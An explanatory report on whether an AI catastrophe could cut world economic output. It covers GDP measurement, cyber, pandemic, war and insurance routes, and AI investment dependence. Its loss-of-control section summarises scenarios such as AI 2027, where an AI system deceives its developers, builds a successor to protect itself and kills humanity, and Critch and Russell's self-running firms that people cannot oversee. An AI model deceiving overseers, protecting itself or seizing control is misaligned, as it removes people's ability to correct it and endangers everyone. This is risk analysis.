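# Could an AI catastrophe cut world economic output? Mechanisms, size and likelihood

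## World output and what counts as a catastrophic fall

Some researchers, officials and AI companies think that advanced artificial intelligence could contribute to a disaster on the scale of a world war or a severe pandemic. Such a disaster would kill people and stop the survivors from working, trading and investing, which would shrink the world economy. People who hold this view describe three routes to such a disaster. The first is misuse, in which people use an AI system to cause harm, for instance by attacking a power grid or making a pathogen. The second is war between states, which AI could make more likely or more destructive. The third is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot readily stop.

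The size of a possible economic fall and its likelihood are separate questions, and loose wording makes both harder to answer. "Catastrophic" can mean $1 billion of damage in an AI law and $10 trillion of losses, ten thousand times as much, in a book on global risks. A trillion dollars of ruined buildings is also different from a trillion dollars of lost output.

### What world output counts

World output, or world gross domestic product (GDP), is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. The definition in Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) covers only final goods and services, which avoids counting anything twice. For example, it includes the loaf a family buys but not the flour the baker bought, because the price of the loaf already includes the value of the flour.

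World output was $118.4 trillion in 2025, up from $111.7 trillion in 2024, according to World Bank data republished by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects more than $128 trillion in 2026, as charted in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). The United States, China, Germany and Japan produce about half of world output. If their output held steady, output everywhere else would have to fall by about 20% to lower the world total by 10%.

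World output rises 8% in dollars, from $118 trillion to $128 trillion, but the IMF forecasts actual growth of 3.1% in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Most of the difference comes from inflation and exchange rates, which can raise or lower the dollar total without any change in production. In the IMF series that DBnomics' *World* reproduces, output in current dollars fell by 5.4% in 2015, when the world economy grew but the dollar rose against other currencies. That was slightly more than the 5.2% fall in 2009, the worst year of a global financial crisis. Economists therefore use real output, which strips out price changes, to judge whether an economy has shrunk.

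The dollar totals above use market exchange rates. For world growth, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) weights countries using purchasing power parity, meaning exchange rates adjusted for what money buys in each place. This gives poorer countries more weight because their prices are lower. A disaster that mainly hit rich countries would therefore reduce the IMF's growth figure less than the dollar total.

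Output is a flow, an amount per year. Buildings, machines, savings and share portfolios are stocks, amounts that exist at a given moment. If an attack destroys a power station worth $5 billion, GDP falls because the station no longer supplies electricity and factories without power stop work. Statisticians do not subtract the $5 billion itself from that year's GDP. They do not subtract ordinary wear and tear either, as the World Bank's notes in FRED make clear. Building a replacement later raises GDP. The lost output may be far smaller than the damage if other stations fill the gap, or far larger if the factories have no other supply.

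Paper wealth can likewise fall without reducing what an economy can produce. On 13 October 2026 investors sold AI-related shares across Asia and South Korea's Kospi index closed 5.5% lower, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The country's factories could still make as many chips as before the fall.

### Four ways to measure a loss

Economists can measure a disaster by how far output falls from its previous peak, how far it falls below its baseline (the path it would have followed without the disaster), how long it takes to recover, or the total loss over some number of years. These measures can give very different results for the same disaster.

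Two hypothetical cases start with world output at 100, which would otherwise have grown by 3% a year. In the first, a disaster cuts output to 95 in the first year, after which it grows by 4% a year as countries rebuild. In the second, output doesn't collapse, but growth slows to 1% a year for five years.

| Measure | Sudden drop | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from the previous peak | 5% | None |
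| Gap below baseline in year 1 | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| Gap below baseline in year 5 | 4.1% | 9.3% |
| Return to the previous peak | Year 3 | Never below it |
| Return to baseline | Year 10 | Only if growth later exceeds 3% |
| Loss added up over five years | 32% of one year's output | 32% of one year's output |

At 2025 output levels, either path would cost the world roughly $38 trillion over five years. Looking only for a fall from the peak would miss the second path. The date of recovery also depends on how recovery is defined. In the sudden drop, output regains its old peak in year 3 but doesn't get back to where it would have been until year 10.

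A dollar figure for the total loss therefore means little without the number of years it covers. Suppose world output would otherwise have grown by 3.1%, from $118.4 trillion in 2025 to about $122 trillion the next year at constant prices. Losing $10 trillion in that one year, equal to 8.4% of 2025 output, would reduce output to $112 trillion. That is about 5% below its previous peak and would be a very severe recession. If the same loss were spread evenly over five years, it would be $2 trillion a year, or 1.7% of 2025 output. Output would still grow by 1.4% in the first year, to $120 trillion, and keep rising after that. Because the world's population is growing by a little under 1% a year, output per person would also rise.

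The baseline is the weak point in two of the four measures, the gap and the added-up loss, because it can't be observed and has to be forecast. Ordinary forecasts miss by amounts that would count as a serious shock. In October 2020, the IMF projected that world output would reach $113.5 trillion in 2025, according to the DBnomics series. The World Bank's figure for that year is about 4% higher, though much of the difference probably reflects prices and exchange rates rather than extra production.

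Disasters also make output harder to measure. The IMF omits Syria from its data from 2011 onward because it lacks adequate figures, and its numbers for Ukraine since 2022 exclude areas under occupation or affected by fighting. If a disaster hit many large economies at once, it might take years to establish how far world output had fallen, and even then the estimate could be rough.

### The thresholds in use

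A global recession is the mildest worldwide downturn that economists formally define. Since 2009 the IMF has defined it as a fall in real world output per person, weighted by purchasing power parity, together with a worsening in at least one of seven other indicators, such as trade, industrial production or unemployment. Five years since the Second World War meet that definition (1975, 1982, 1991, 2009 and 2020). Because the definition uses output per person, total output can grow slightly in a global recession. Before 2009 the IMF used a looser rule of thumb that treated world growth of 3% or less as equivalent to a recession, a threshold far short of catastrophe. The IMF's July 2026 growth forecast of 3.0% would have met it.

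Economists who study rare disasters use a much higher threshold. Robert Barro and José Ursúa compiled long historical records of falls of at least 10% in a country's real output or consumption per person, measured from peak to trough over one or more years. This threshold applies to single countries, which can fall that far while the world economy grows. In October 2026 the IMF expected the war in the Middle East to shrink the economies of Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar by about 16% each that year, Khaleej Times reported, while the world economy grew. For world output to fall by 10%, many countries, or a few of the very largest, would have to suffer severe falls at the same time.

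Writers on global risk start from harm in general rather than from output. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book of essays edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could cause death and destruction on a global scale. The editors would exclude a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, and include one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses, even if it left some regions unscathed. They declined to draw an exact line between those levels.

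The death toll and the dollar amount in that upper figure are not economically equivalent. Ten million deaths is about 0.12% of today's population, and a disaster could kill that many people while barely changing world output, or cost $10 trillion with few deaths. The $10 trillion has also shrunk relative to world output, from about 16% in 2008 to 8.4% in 2025. It will be under 7% if output passes $150 trillion by 2030, as the IMF forecasts in Voronoi's *The $150 Trillion Global Economy in 2030* (2026) imply.

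AI laws and company policies set far lower thresholds. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The world produces $1 billion of output in less than five minutes. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set a higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for. The threshold for "severe harm" is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used nearly the same figures to illustrate catastrophic risk in its first safety policy, published in 2023.

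Low thresholds make sense for legislators and developers, who want to prevent dangerous events, including ones much too small to show up in world statistics. But a warning that a model might cross one of these thresholds doesn't imply that world output might fall catastrophically.

| Threshold | What it measures | Share of 2025 world output |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over $1 billion of property damage | 0.0008% |
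| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Roughly 0.2% to 0.8% |
| IMF global recession | Any fall in real world output per person, plus one other worsening indicator | No minimum size |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | $10 trillion of economic losses | 8.4% |
| Rare disasters | A fall of 10% or more in one country's output or consumption per person | Depends on the country; $11.8 trillion if the whole world fell by 10% |

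The percentages give only a sense of scale, because none of the dollar thresholds translates directly into a fall in GDP. California's figure is for damaged property, which is a stock, and "economic damage" or "losses" could mix stocks with flows.

From here on, a large fall means a drop in real world output of 1% to 10% from its previous peak, and a catastrophic fall means a drop of 10% or more within a few years. In 2025 dollars, the threshold between them is a drop of $11.8 trillion. If that drop came in a single year in which output would otherwise have grown by 3.1%, output would be about $15.5 trillion below baseline. Even Bostrom and Cirkovic's $10 trillion, if it all fell in one year, would therefore be a large fall and not a catastrophic one. Both definitions measure from the previous peak because that requires no guess about what output would have been without the disaster. However,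 they don't count a long stagnation, like the slow-growth path above, as a fall, however much output is lost. Wherever an estimate exists, the fall should therefore be reported with the output loss, meaning the gap below baseline added up over a stated number of years.

### Disasters and ordinary slumps

AI could also cause a recession without a disaster. In October 2026 Silvana Tenreyro, the IMF's chief economist, named a reassessment of AI's profitability that would drive down investment and asset prices as one of the main dangers to growth, Khaleej Times reported. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called AI's effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami". She estimated that it would affect around 40% of jobs worldwide, according to The Korea Times, though her figure includes jobs that AI improves as well as those it downgrades or eliminates.

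In a slump of this kind, power stations and workers are unharmed, and output falls because households and firms spend less. Governments can respond by lowering interest rates or increasing public spending. Those measures help much less when an attack has cut the electricity or an outbreak keeps people at home, because extra spending does not restore the ability to produce. Claiming that AI could cause a fall in share prices or a wave of job losses, even a severe one, is therefore different from claiming that it could contribute to a catastrophe.

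The IMF credits strong AI investment with offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East in 2026. If a cyber attack or an accident led investors to abandon AI, the world economy would lose that support as well as suffering the direct damage. The attack or accident would be the trigger, the event that starts the disaster. The economy's dependence on AI spending would be an amplifier, a feature that makes the total loss larger than the direct damage.

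## How misuse and war could reach the whole economy

The world produces about $324 billion of goods and services a day. To cause a catastrophic fall in a year when output would otherwise have grown by 3.1%, a disaster would have to stop all production everywhere for about 46 days, half of it for three months, or an eighth of it for the whole year. Outside a nuclear war, direct damage alone would rarely do this. The losses would have to last and spread beyond the places the disaster hit.

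### Why a small input can stop a lot of production

Suppose an economy produces goods worth $100 a year and its firms spend $2 of that on one input, such as computer chips. An attack halves the supply, so chips worth $1 are missing. If every product needs a fixed number of chips and firms can find no replacement, they can make only half as many products. Output falls by $50, fifty times the value of the missing chips. The loss shrinks as firms find substitutes:

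| Share of the missing chips that firms replace | Value of chips available | Output | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $50 | $50 |
| Half | $1.50 | $75 | $25 |
| 90% | $1.90 | $95 | $5 |
| All | $2.00 | $100 | None |

Substitutes usually cost more than what they replace, but even at three times the normal price, replacing every missing chip would add only $2 to firms' costs. These figures are annual, so the loss also depends on how long a shortage lasts. A shortage that halved output for one month and then ended would cut that year's output by about 4%.

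Economists describe how easily firms can switch with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If an input becomes 1% more expensive relative to other inputs, firms cut their use of it, relative to the others, by σ%. In a standard model where σ stays constant and all other inputs remain available, output as a share of its normal level is

Y = (0.98 + 0.02 × x^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

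and x is the share of the input that firms can still get. With half the input gone, output falls by 2% if σ is 0.5, by 6% if σ is 0.2, by 24% if σ is 0.1, and by nearly 50% as σ approaches zero. A common rule of thumb, which multiplies the input's share of output by the percentage lost, would give only 1%. It works for small shocks and fails for large ones that leave firms few alternatives.

So a small difference in σ separates a mild recession from a catastrophe, and nobody can measure σ in advance for a kind of shock that has never happened. σ also changes over time, because most firms can do almost nothing in the first hour of a blackout but can redesign their products and find new suppliers over several years.

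Not all firms use the missing input, but many buy from or sell to firms that do. A car plant that lacks one chip stops buying seats, so the seat maker loses output even though it has all its own inputs. Stocks of parts delay these losses. A plant with three weeks of parts can keep running for three weeks before it stops, so a short interruption may barely reduce output while a slightly longer one reduces it a great deal.

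### A cyber attack on power, payments or shared software

AI makes it cheaper to attempt to break into computer systems. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, security researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe how a rented model can now continuously do work that once needed a team of experienced operators. The campaigns they review exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords, and they conclude that AI does not yet let attackers into systems whose owners maintain sound security. But an incident in the same paper casts doubt on that conclusion. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

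Once attackers are inside, the economic damage depends on what they can disable. Without electricity, factories, shops and water pumps stop within hours unless they have generators. Generators need fuel deliveries, which depend on working pumps and phones. Engineers can often restore power within days if the equipment survives, but repairs can take many months if the attack damages custom-built machinery.

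A failure of payments stops firms that could otherwise produce normally. A wholesaler who can't receive money from shops soon can't pay farmers or drivers. Banks also rely on incoming payments to cover the ones they have to send. If customers hear that attackers have altered one bank's records, they may withdraw money from other banks too, because they can't tell which records are sound.

Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, warned in June 2026 that advanced AI in the wrong hands "can be used to destroy the financial system", according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*. Mythos, an Anthropic model, is unusually good at finding security flaws. In October the IMF issued a more limited warning that severe cyber incidents could disrupt critical financial infrastructure and undermine confidence in markets, as reported in The Irish Times' *International Monetary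 Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). Neither warning included an explanation of how an attack would keep the world's payments down for weeks.

Shared software could spread an attack across countries. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of an outage in a given week. If their systems are independent, about ten firms will be down in a typical week, with little effect on the economy. If they all rely on one supplier, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 go down together. The average is ten outages a week in both cases, but a failure at the shared supplier takes down a hundred times that many firms at once. AI providers are becoming shared suppliers of this kind. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of business AI deployments depend on just three model providers.

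### A deliberately caused pandemic

A pandemic lowers output in three ways: people fall ill or die, others stay at home to avoid infection, and governments close workplaces and borders. Illness alone reduces output only slightly. If 30% of workers each missed two weeks, the economy would lose a little over 1% of the year's work. If fear and closures together cut output by 20% for three months, the year's output would fall by 5%.

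Evidence from covid suggests that fear kept more people away from shops than legal closures did. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, 2021) used phone data to compare visits to businesses in neighbouring American areas with different rules. Visits fell by about 60%, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that. Lifting restrictions would therefore not have brought most customers back while the disease was spreading.

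A deliberate outbreak could frighten people for longer than a natural one, because whoever caused it might do so again. It could also start a war if a government blamed another state. A disease much deadlier than covid might keep essential workers at home, including those who run power stations, deliver food and staff hospitals. These workers would be the input that nothing replaces, as in the numerical example. Nobody knows how many of them would stay away, or how well governments could protect and pay those who came in.

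Pandemics have shut down much of the world before, so there is precedent for the economic damage. It is far less certain whether AI can enable an attacker to start a pandemic they could not start without it, and answering that requires tests of AI systems rather than economic analysis.

### A war that AI helps to start or widen

States might attack each other's AI projects before those projects succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state that built AI far beyond human ability could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a technology executive. Either outcome would harm the state's rivals, giving them reason to sabotage the project first. They might start with spying and covert cyber attacks on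 the systems that train the AI, then move on to physical attacks on data centres.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect it to keep the peace, since a state that knows its rivals can wreck its project has less reason to race. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

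The argument for stability depends on states seeing how advanced their rivals' AI is and agreeing on what would justify an attack. But AI progress gives no signal as clear as a missile launch. A government that thinks its chance to act is running out might strike on weak evidence, and one that expects a strike might hide its data centres or attack first. Chip plants are also tempting targets, because they take years to replace and supply many projects at once.

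A strike on a data centre would do little by itself to world output. The main economic danger would be retaliation that grew into a wider war. Goldman Sachs put worldwide AI investment at 0.9% of world output in 2026, according to Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), so a strike that destroyed a tenth of what that investment builds in a year would destroy assets worth less than 0.1% of world output.

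War could also begin by mistake. If two opposing armed forces used AI to interpret radar, satellite images and network traffic, one side's system might detect unusual activity and recommend a higher state of alert. The other side's system might then detect that alert and recommend the same. Each response would be sensible on its own, but together they could bring both sides close to war before officials could check what had caused the first alert. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Faster automated systems could leave less time for such a judgement, though they could also prevent errors if they interpreted the evidence better than tired or frightened people do. No known war has started through an exchange between AI systems, so this route to war remains conjecture.

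Such a war could damage supply most if it involved Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that AI companies buy. A blockade or an invasion could stop exports even if the factories were undamaged. Chipmakers are building plants in the United States, Japan and elsewhere, but each takes years to build and equip. Cars, phones, medical equipment and data centres all need chips, so losing Taiwan's exports comes closest to the example of an input with no quick replacement. Older types of chip have more sources, which would limit the loss.

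AI could raise or lower the risk of war over Taiwan. Leaders who think AI will decide which country dominates may see more to gain from cutting off a rival's chips. But they may also be deterred because their own companies need the same factories and the United States would have a stronger reason to defend the island.

The economic effects of war are much better documented than these routes into war. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* found that conflict causes losses of output that last well beyond the wartime shock. It also describes how the war in the Middle East affected countries that were not fighting, through commodity prices, inflation expectations and tighter credit. Countries near the fighting suffered most. Between July and October 2026, the IMF cut its forecast for Saudi Arabia's economic growth that year from 1.7% to -3.3%, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says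 AI investment propping up global growth*.

### When insurers withdraw

A disaster can stop economic activity in places it didn't damage if insurers decide they can no longer judge the risk and withdraw cover. Banks often require borrowers to insure what the loan pays for, and companies need liability cover before they sign contracts.

Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused total losses in the United States of about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $14 billion from loss of life and $42 billion from property damage. They attribute most of the rest to consumers' fear. Insurers raised prices and stopped covering terrorism. As a result, some borrowers could not meet the terms of their loans, commercial aircraft were grounded and large building projects stopped. Insurers returned to the market after the federal government agreed to share the losses from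 future attacks.

Trout and colleagues fear that AI could cause a larger version of this. Ordinary insurance policies that don't mention AI cover much of the risk from AI systems, so insurers have neither priced nor measured it. After a disaster, they might rush to exclude AI altogether, and companies that couldn't get cover would stop using it. Trout and colleagues suggest that about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of GDP this way.

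The 2001 attacks offer weak support for that figure. Total losses then were less than three times the direct losses, whereas $3 trillion of lost output would be thirty times the $100 billion of damage. AI may reach more of the economy than terrorism cover did, and a freeze could last longer, but the paper contains no model that produces the larger ratio. Over five years, the period the paper uses for comparable cyber disasters, $3 trillion would be about 0.5% of world output. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers, which have a commercial interest in wider AI cover.

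### Dependence on AI investment

A disaster involving AI could also frighten the investors whose spending supports the world economy. On 16 November 2026 Georgieva said that the world economy was "standing on one leg", the AI leg, and that financial trouble could follow if that leg wobbled. According to Daily Tribune's *IMF* (2026), she put the value of circular financing among AI companies at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt. In these deals a technology company invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on the investor's chips or computing services. If the developer fails, the investor loses its stake and a customer, and lenders to either company may also lose money. Wilkins (2026), in *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*, points out that the arrangement also makes it hard to tell how much demand comes from outside customers.

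Georgieva's other remarks don't support Wilkins's reading that she thinks the economy is "teetering on the brink of disaster". She called the financing "not a huge size", though growing rapidly, and said that recent market swings had been orderly and were unlikely to cause wider disruption. In October, she had been more specific about how losses might spread. According to Mint's *'Love it, hate it, or fear it'*, she said that heavy borrowing by the largest data-centre companies and the concentration of the world's wealth in American shares could magnify a downturn.

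In the IMF's October 2026 scenario for a collapse in AI investment, disappointing productivity or profits lead companies to cut investment, and share prices fall. American shares lose 20%, according to UA.News' *IMF chief warns of $1 trillion in circular AI financing risks*, and by 2028 world output is 1.1% below baseline. American output falls by 1.8%, according to bdnews24's *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). A Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), instead reports a cut of up to 1.3 percentage points in world growth in 2028. The world economy would keep growing on either figure, and an IMF official said a global recession was unlikely even in this scenario.

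The scenario doesn't begin with a disaster, but according to 凤凰网, the IMF also said that AI going out of control, or a devastating cyber attack using AI, could shake investors' confidence. A disaster that would otherwise lower world output by 5% might then lower it by about 6%. The combined effect could be smaller if the disaster had already stopped the building work that investors would have cancelled, or larger if banks were already in trouble. A war over Taiwan would reduce AI investment both by stopping the supply of chips and by frightening the people who pay for them.

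Countries that sell AI equipment would feel such a collapse first. Trade in AI goods grew by 29% between 2023 and 2025, while total world trade grew by 8.3%. Without AI goods, world trade would have grown by only 4.6%, according to the IMF's chief economist. In September 2026, South Korea's exports were more than 80% higher than a year earlier.

### How the Citrini scenario differs

In February 2026, James van Geelen and Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* through the financial research firm Citrini Research. They presented it as a thought exercise, not a prediction. In their scenario, AI does office work so well and cheaply that companies lay off large numbers of well-paid employees, who then spend less, compete for worse jobs and fall behind on their mortgages. American unemployment reaches 10.2%, the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls by 38%, and losses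 spread to lenders.

This scenario is an ordinary slump in demand, because nobody attacks anything and the AI does what its owners want. Governments could counter it by taxing the owners of AI and giving money to households.

Van Geelen and Shah also describe "ghost GDP", where measured output keeps growing while households can't afford to buy it. In that case, world output need not fall. This is hard to reconcile with national accounts, because somebody must buy what firms produce, or the goods pile up unsold until firms cut production. Their scenario matters here mainly because it could make a disaster worse, since households that had already lost their wages would have fewer savings to live on when an attack or an outbreak came.

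### Where each chain could break

The strongest evidence is that known kinds of shock lower output. There is weaker evidence that AI would cause or worsen such a shock, and that the losses would spread worldwide and last.

| Route | Well supported | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | AI lowers the cost of attacking poorly protected systems; losing power or payments stops production | One attack disables essential systems in many countries for weeks |
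| Pandemic | Illness and fear of infection lower output in many countries at once | AI enables an attacker who would otherwise fail |
| War | War causes lasting losses and spreads them through energy, trade and credit; advanced chips have few sources | Fear of a rival's AI, or a misreading by automated systems, starts the war |
| Insurance | Loss of cover can stop undamaged businesses | The total loss reaches thirty times the direct damage |
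| AI investment | Many economies now depend on it for growth | A disaster sets off a collapse much worse than the IMF's scenario |

The hardest part of cutting world output through a cyber attack would be making the disruption last. Hospitals and factories can run generators, shops can take cash, and staff can do some work on paper. Companies can restore software from backups without rebuilding anything. Current attacks by AI also tend to be noisy, Woodward and Rogoyski report, which helps defenders stop them early. Firms can often catch up afterwards, so a firm that closes for a week loses less than a week's output. But working without computers requires people who still know how to do it and records they can reach, and few companies practise doing it for a month.

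People can adapt to a pandemic. Many can work from home, companies learn which precautions allow them to reopen, and governments can support incomes until vaccines or treatments eventually reduce the fear. Adapting works least well against a very deadly disease that spreads before doctors recognise it, because producing food and power still requires people to go to work.

The war in the Middle East has tested how well economies cope when supply is interrupted. With oil above $100 a barrel, countries and companies drew on their reserves, found other suppliers and used less. The IMF's deputy research director said that without those measures world growth would have dropped to 2.5% in 2026, compared with the 3.1% the IMF now expects, according to The Straits Times. She added that their effect was fading as the war went on. American tariffs were a milder test. They cut China's exports to the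 United States in 2025, but higher sales to other parts of Asia made up for the fall, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026*.

However, oil and ordinary consumer goods have many producers and buyers, and stored oil can be released within days. The world has no comparable reserve of advanced chips and no spare factories to make them. Resilience to an oil shock is therefore good evidence about wars like this one but poor evidence about a war over Taiwan or between nuclear powers.

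Central banks can stop a technical failure from becoming a banking crisis by lending to sound banks that can't collect what others owe them. They can't repair a corrupted ledger, and they have less freedom than usual to support the wider economy. The Irish Times reported that the IMF expects world inflation of 4.7% in 2026, with interest rates already rising and many governments deep in debt. If a disaster also made energy or goods scarce, prices would rise further, and cutting interest rates to help the survivors could worsen inflation.

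## Whether loss of control would lower output

In the best-known accounts of loss of control, world output rises for years before anything goes visibly wrong. People give control of factories, budgets and weapons only to AI systems that seem useful, and useful systems raise production. Output might later disappear because everyone dies, keep growing while people lose out, or collapse when people switch the systems off.

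"Loss of control" covers very different events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use "deviation" for an event that causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can stop it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They placed twelve scenarios from earlier writing on this scale, using economic impact as a proxy for how severe and lasting each would be. They left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it was too uncertain. Economic impact would be a poor measure of it anyway, since people can lose power while the economy grows.

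### A sudden takeover

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By September 2027 the company's Agent-4 system does AI research better than any person and has goals its developers did not intend. Staff find signs that it is deceiving them, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose purpose is to protect Agent-4.

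In the AI 2027 scenario, GDP is "ballooning" in December 2027 and its growth is "stratospheric" in 2028. Tax revenue grows as quickly, and governments treat people who lose their jobs generously. The United States and China waive regulations for AI-run factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. This robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary of the scenario, dates the automation of most of the economy to about 2029. By then most people live on a luxurious basic income and the Dow Jones share index has passed one million. In mid-2030 the AI in charge releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

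On this path, annual GDP figures would not show a fall before the deaths, and nobody would survive to publish later ones. Job figures would give little more warning. In October 2027, AI already does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but American unemployment has risen only slightly and economists still disagree about AI's effects.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control without any AI system plotting to take it. In its account, firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose both their wages and their influence over what firms produce.

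People could lose control to AI without anyone intending it. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to rivals that let AI decide. People who expect AI to take over a skilled job stop training for it, which leaves firms with fewer alternatives to AI. A government that raises most of its taxes from AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens content, and AI companies can spend part of those profits on lobbying against limits.

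Kulveit and his co-authors describe a milder and a more extreme result. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than they are now but control a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to afford necessities, because automated firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Output could grow equally fast in both cases, as in this hypothetical example, which applies the American share of consumer spending to the world:

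| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| What people consume | 70 | 105 | 35 |
| Everything else, mostly robots, factories and data centres | 30 | 295 | 365 |
| People's share of output | 70% | 26% | 9% |

World output quadruples in both futures, but people consume 50% more than today in one and 50% less in the other. Price statistics could hide part of this difference, because average prices might barely change if food and housing became much more expensive while entertainment and advice became almost free. Wages could also be misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task.

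The automated firms can buy robots and data centres from each other, so this output would have buyers, unlike the "ghost GDP" in the Citrini scenario. National accounts count such purchases as investment, so output can keep growing even while households spend less.

A critique of these gradual scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a strong assumption, because voters would lose their wages before their votes, and could use those votes to tax or restrict AI. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that economic, cultural and political pressures would reinforce each other and make resistance harder. They have no direct precedent to cite, because no state has ever managed without its people's labour. States that live on oil revenue come closest, and they range from dictatorships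 to democracies such as Norway.

### Firms that run themselves

Another account ends with people regaining control, but only after enormous harm. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies by who is responsible, and illustrates each with a short fictional story. In "The Production Web", companies buy software that first assists managers and then replaces them. Productivity rises sharply and life improves in almost every country. Companies that keep human staff can't match their rivals' prices, so nearly all automate fully or close.

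Automated firms in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing then begin to supply one another with everything they need. They pursue a mix of profit, size and status, goals their software learned by imitating human executives. Auditors can't follow what the firms are doing, and even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the firms still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that they don't, people rely on them for basic needs. The firms go on using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

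In the best ending, people manage to shut the firms down, but the shutdown causes a catastrophic fall in output, followed by decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. GDP would therefore look healthy while people were losing control and collapse once they regained it. In the worst ending, people fight the firms or die out.

Another of their stories describes a slow decline. Governments use AI to negotiate treaties, and the software learns to keep its users engaged. It settles small disputes while making the agreements more and more complicated. International trade gradually shrinks, no country can negotiate its way out, and wars become more frequent. World output might never fall 1% below its peak, but the loss relative to the baseline could grow for decades.

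Stories like these show that a sequence of events is conceivable, but Critch and Russell do not estimate how likely theirs are. They do give one real example of programs doing unintended harm, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of American shares by more than $1 trillion within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage, and the loss was in paper wealth, so the crash is weak evidence that automated firms could do lasting harm to production.

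### Whose output GDP would count

International rules for national accounts count an activity as production only if a household, company, government or similar body controls it and takes responsibility for it. Fish growing wild in the open ocean add nothing to GDP because nature produces them unaided. A company with no human staff would count as long as the law recognised it, so statisticians would include the robot factories of 2029 in *AI 2027*. The factories would keep running after the deaths in 2030, but their GDP would be undefined without law, owners or prices.

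Critch and Russell compare a self-contained web of automated firms to an algal bloom, which takes in energy and materials and sometimes poisons the life around it. Most people wouldn't call the growth of a bloom prosperity. But if robots mostly built more robots, GDP would count the new ones as investment whether or not people benefited.

Dividing output by population doesn't solve the problem. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, plot five possible paths of world GDP per person to 2050, ranging from an "intelligence explosion" to human extinction. But output per person is undefined when nobody is alive, and it would stay the same in a disaster that killed half of humanity and halved output. Deaths and survivors' consumption would be better measures of a loss of control. A definition based on a 10% fall in world output would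 capture the shutdown in "The Production Web" but miss both kinds of gradual disempowerment.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith breaks the case for a takeover into steps and gives each one a probability. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He asks whether they will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential.

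Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying down the list gives the chance that they all hold.

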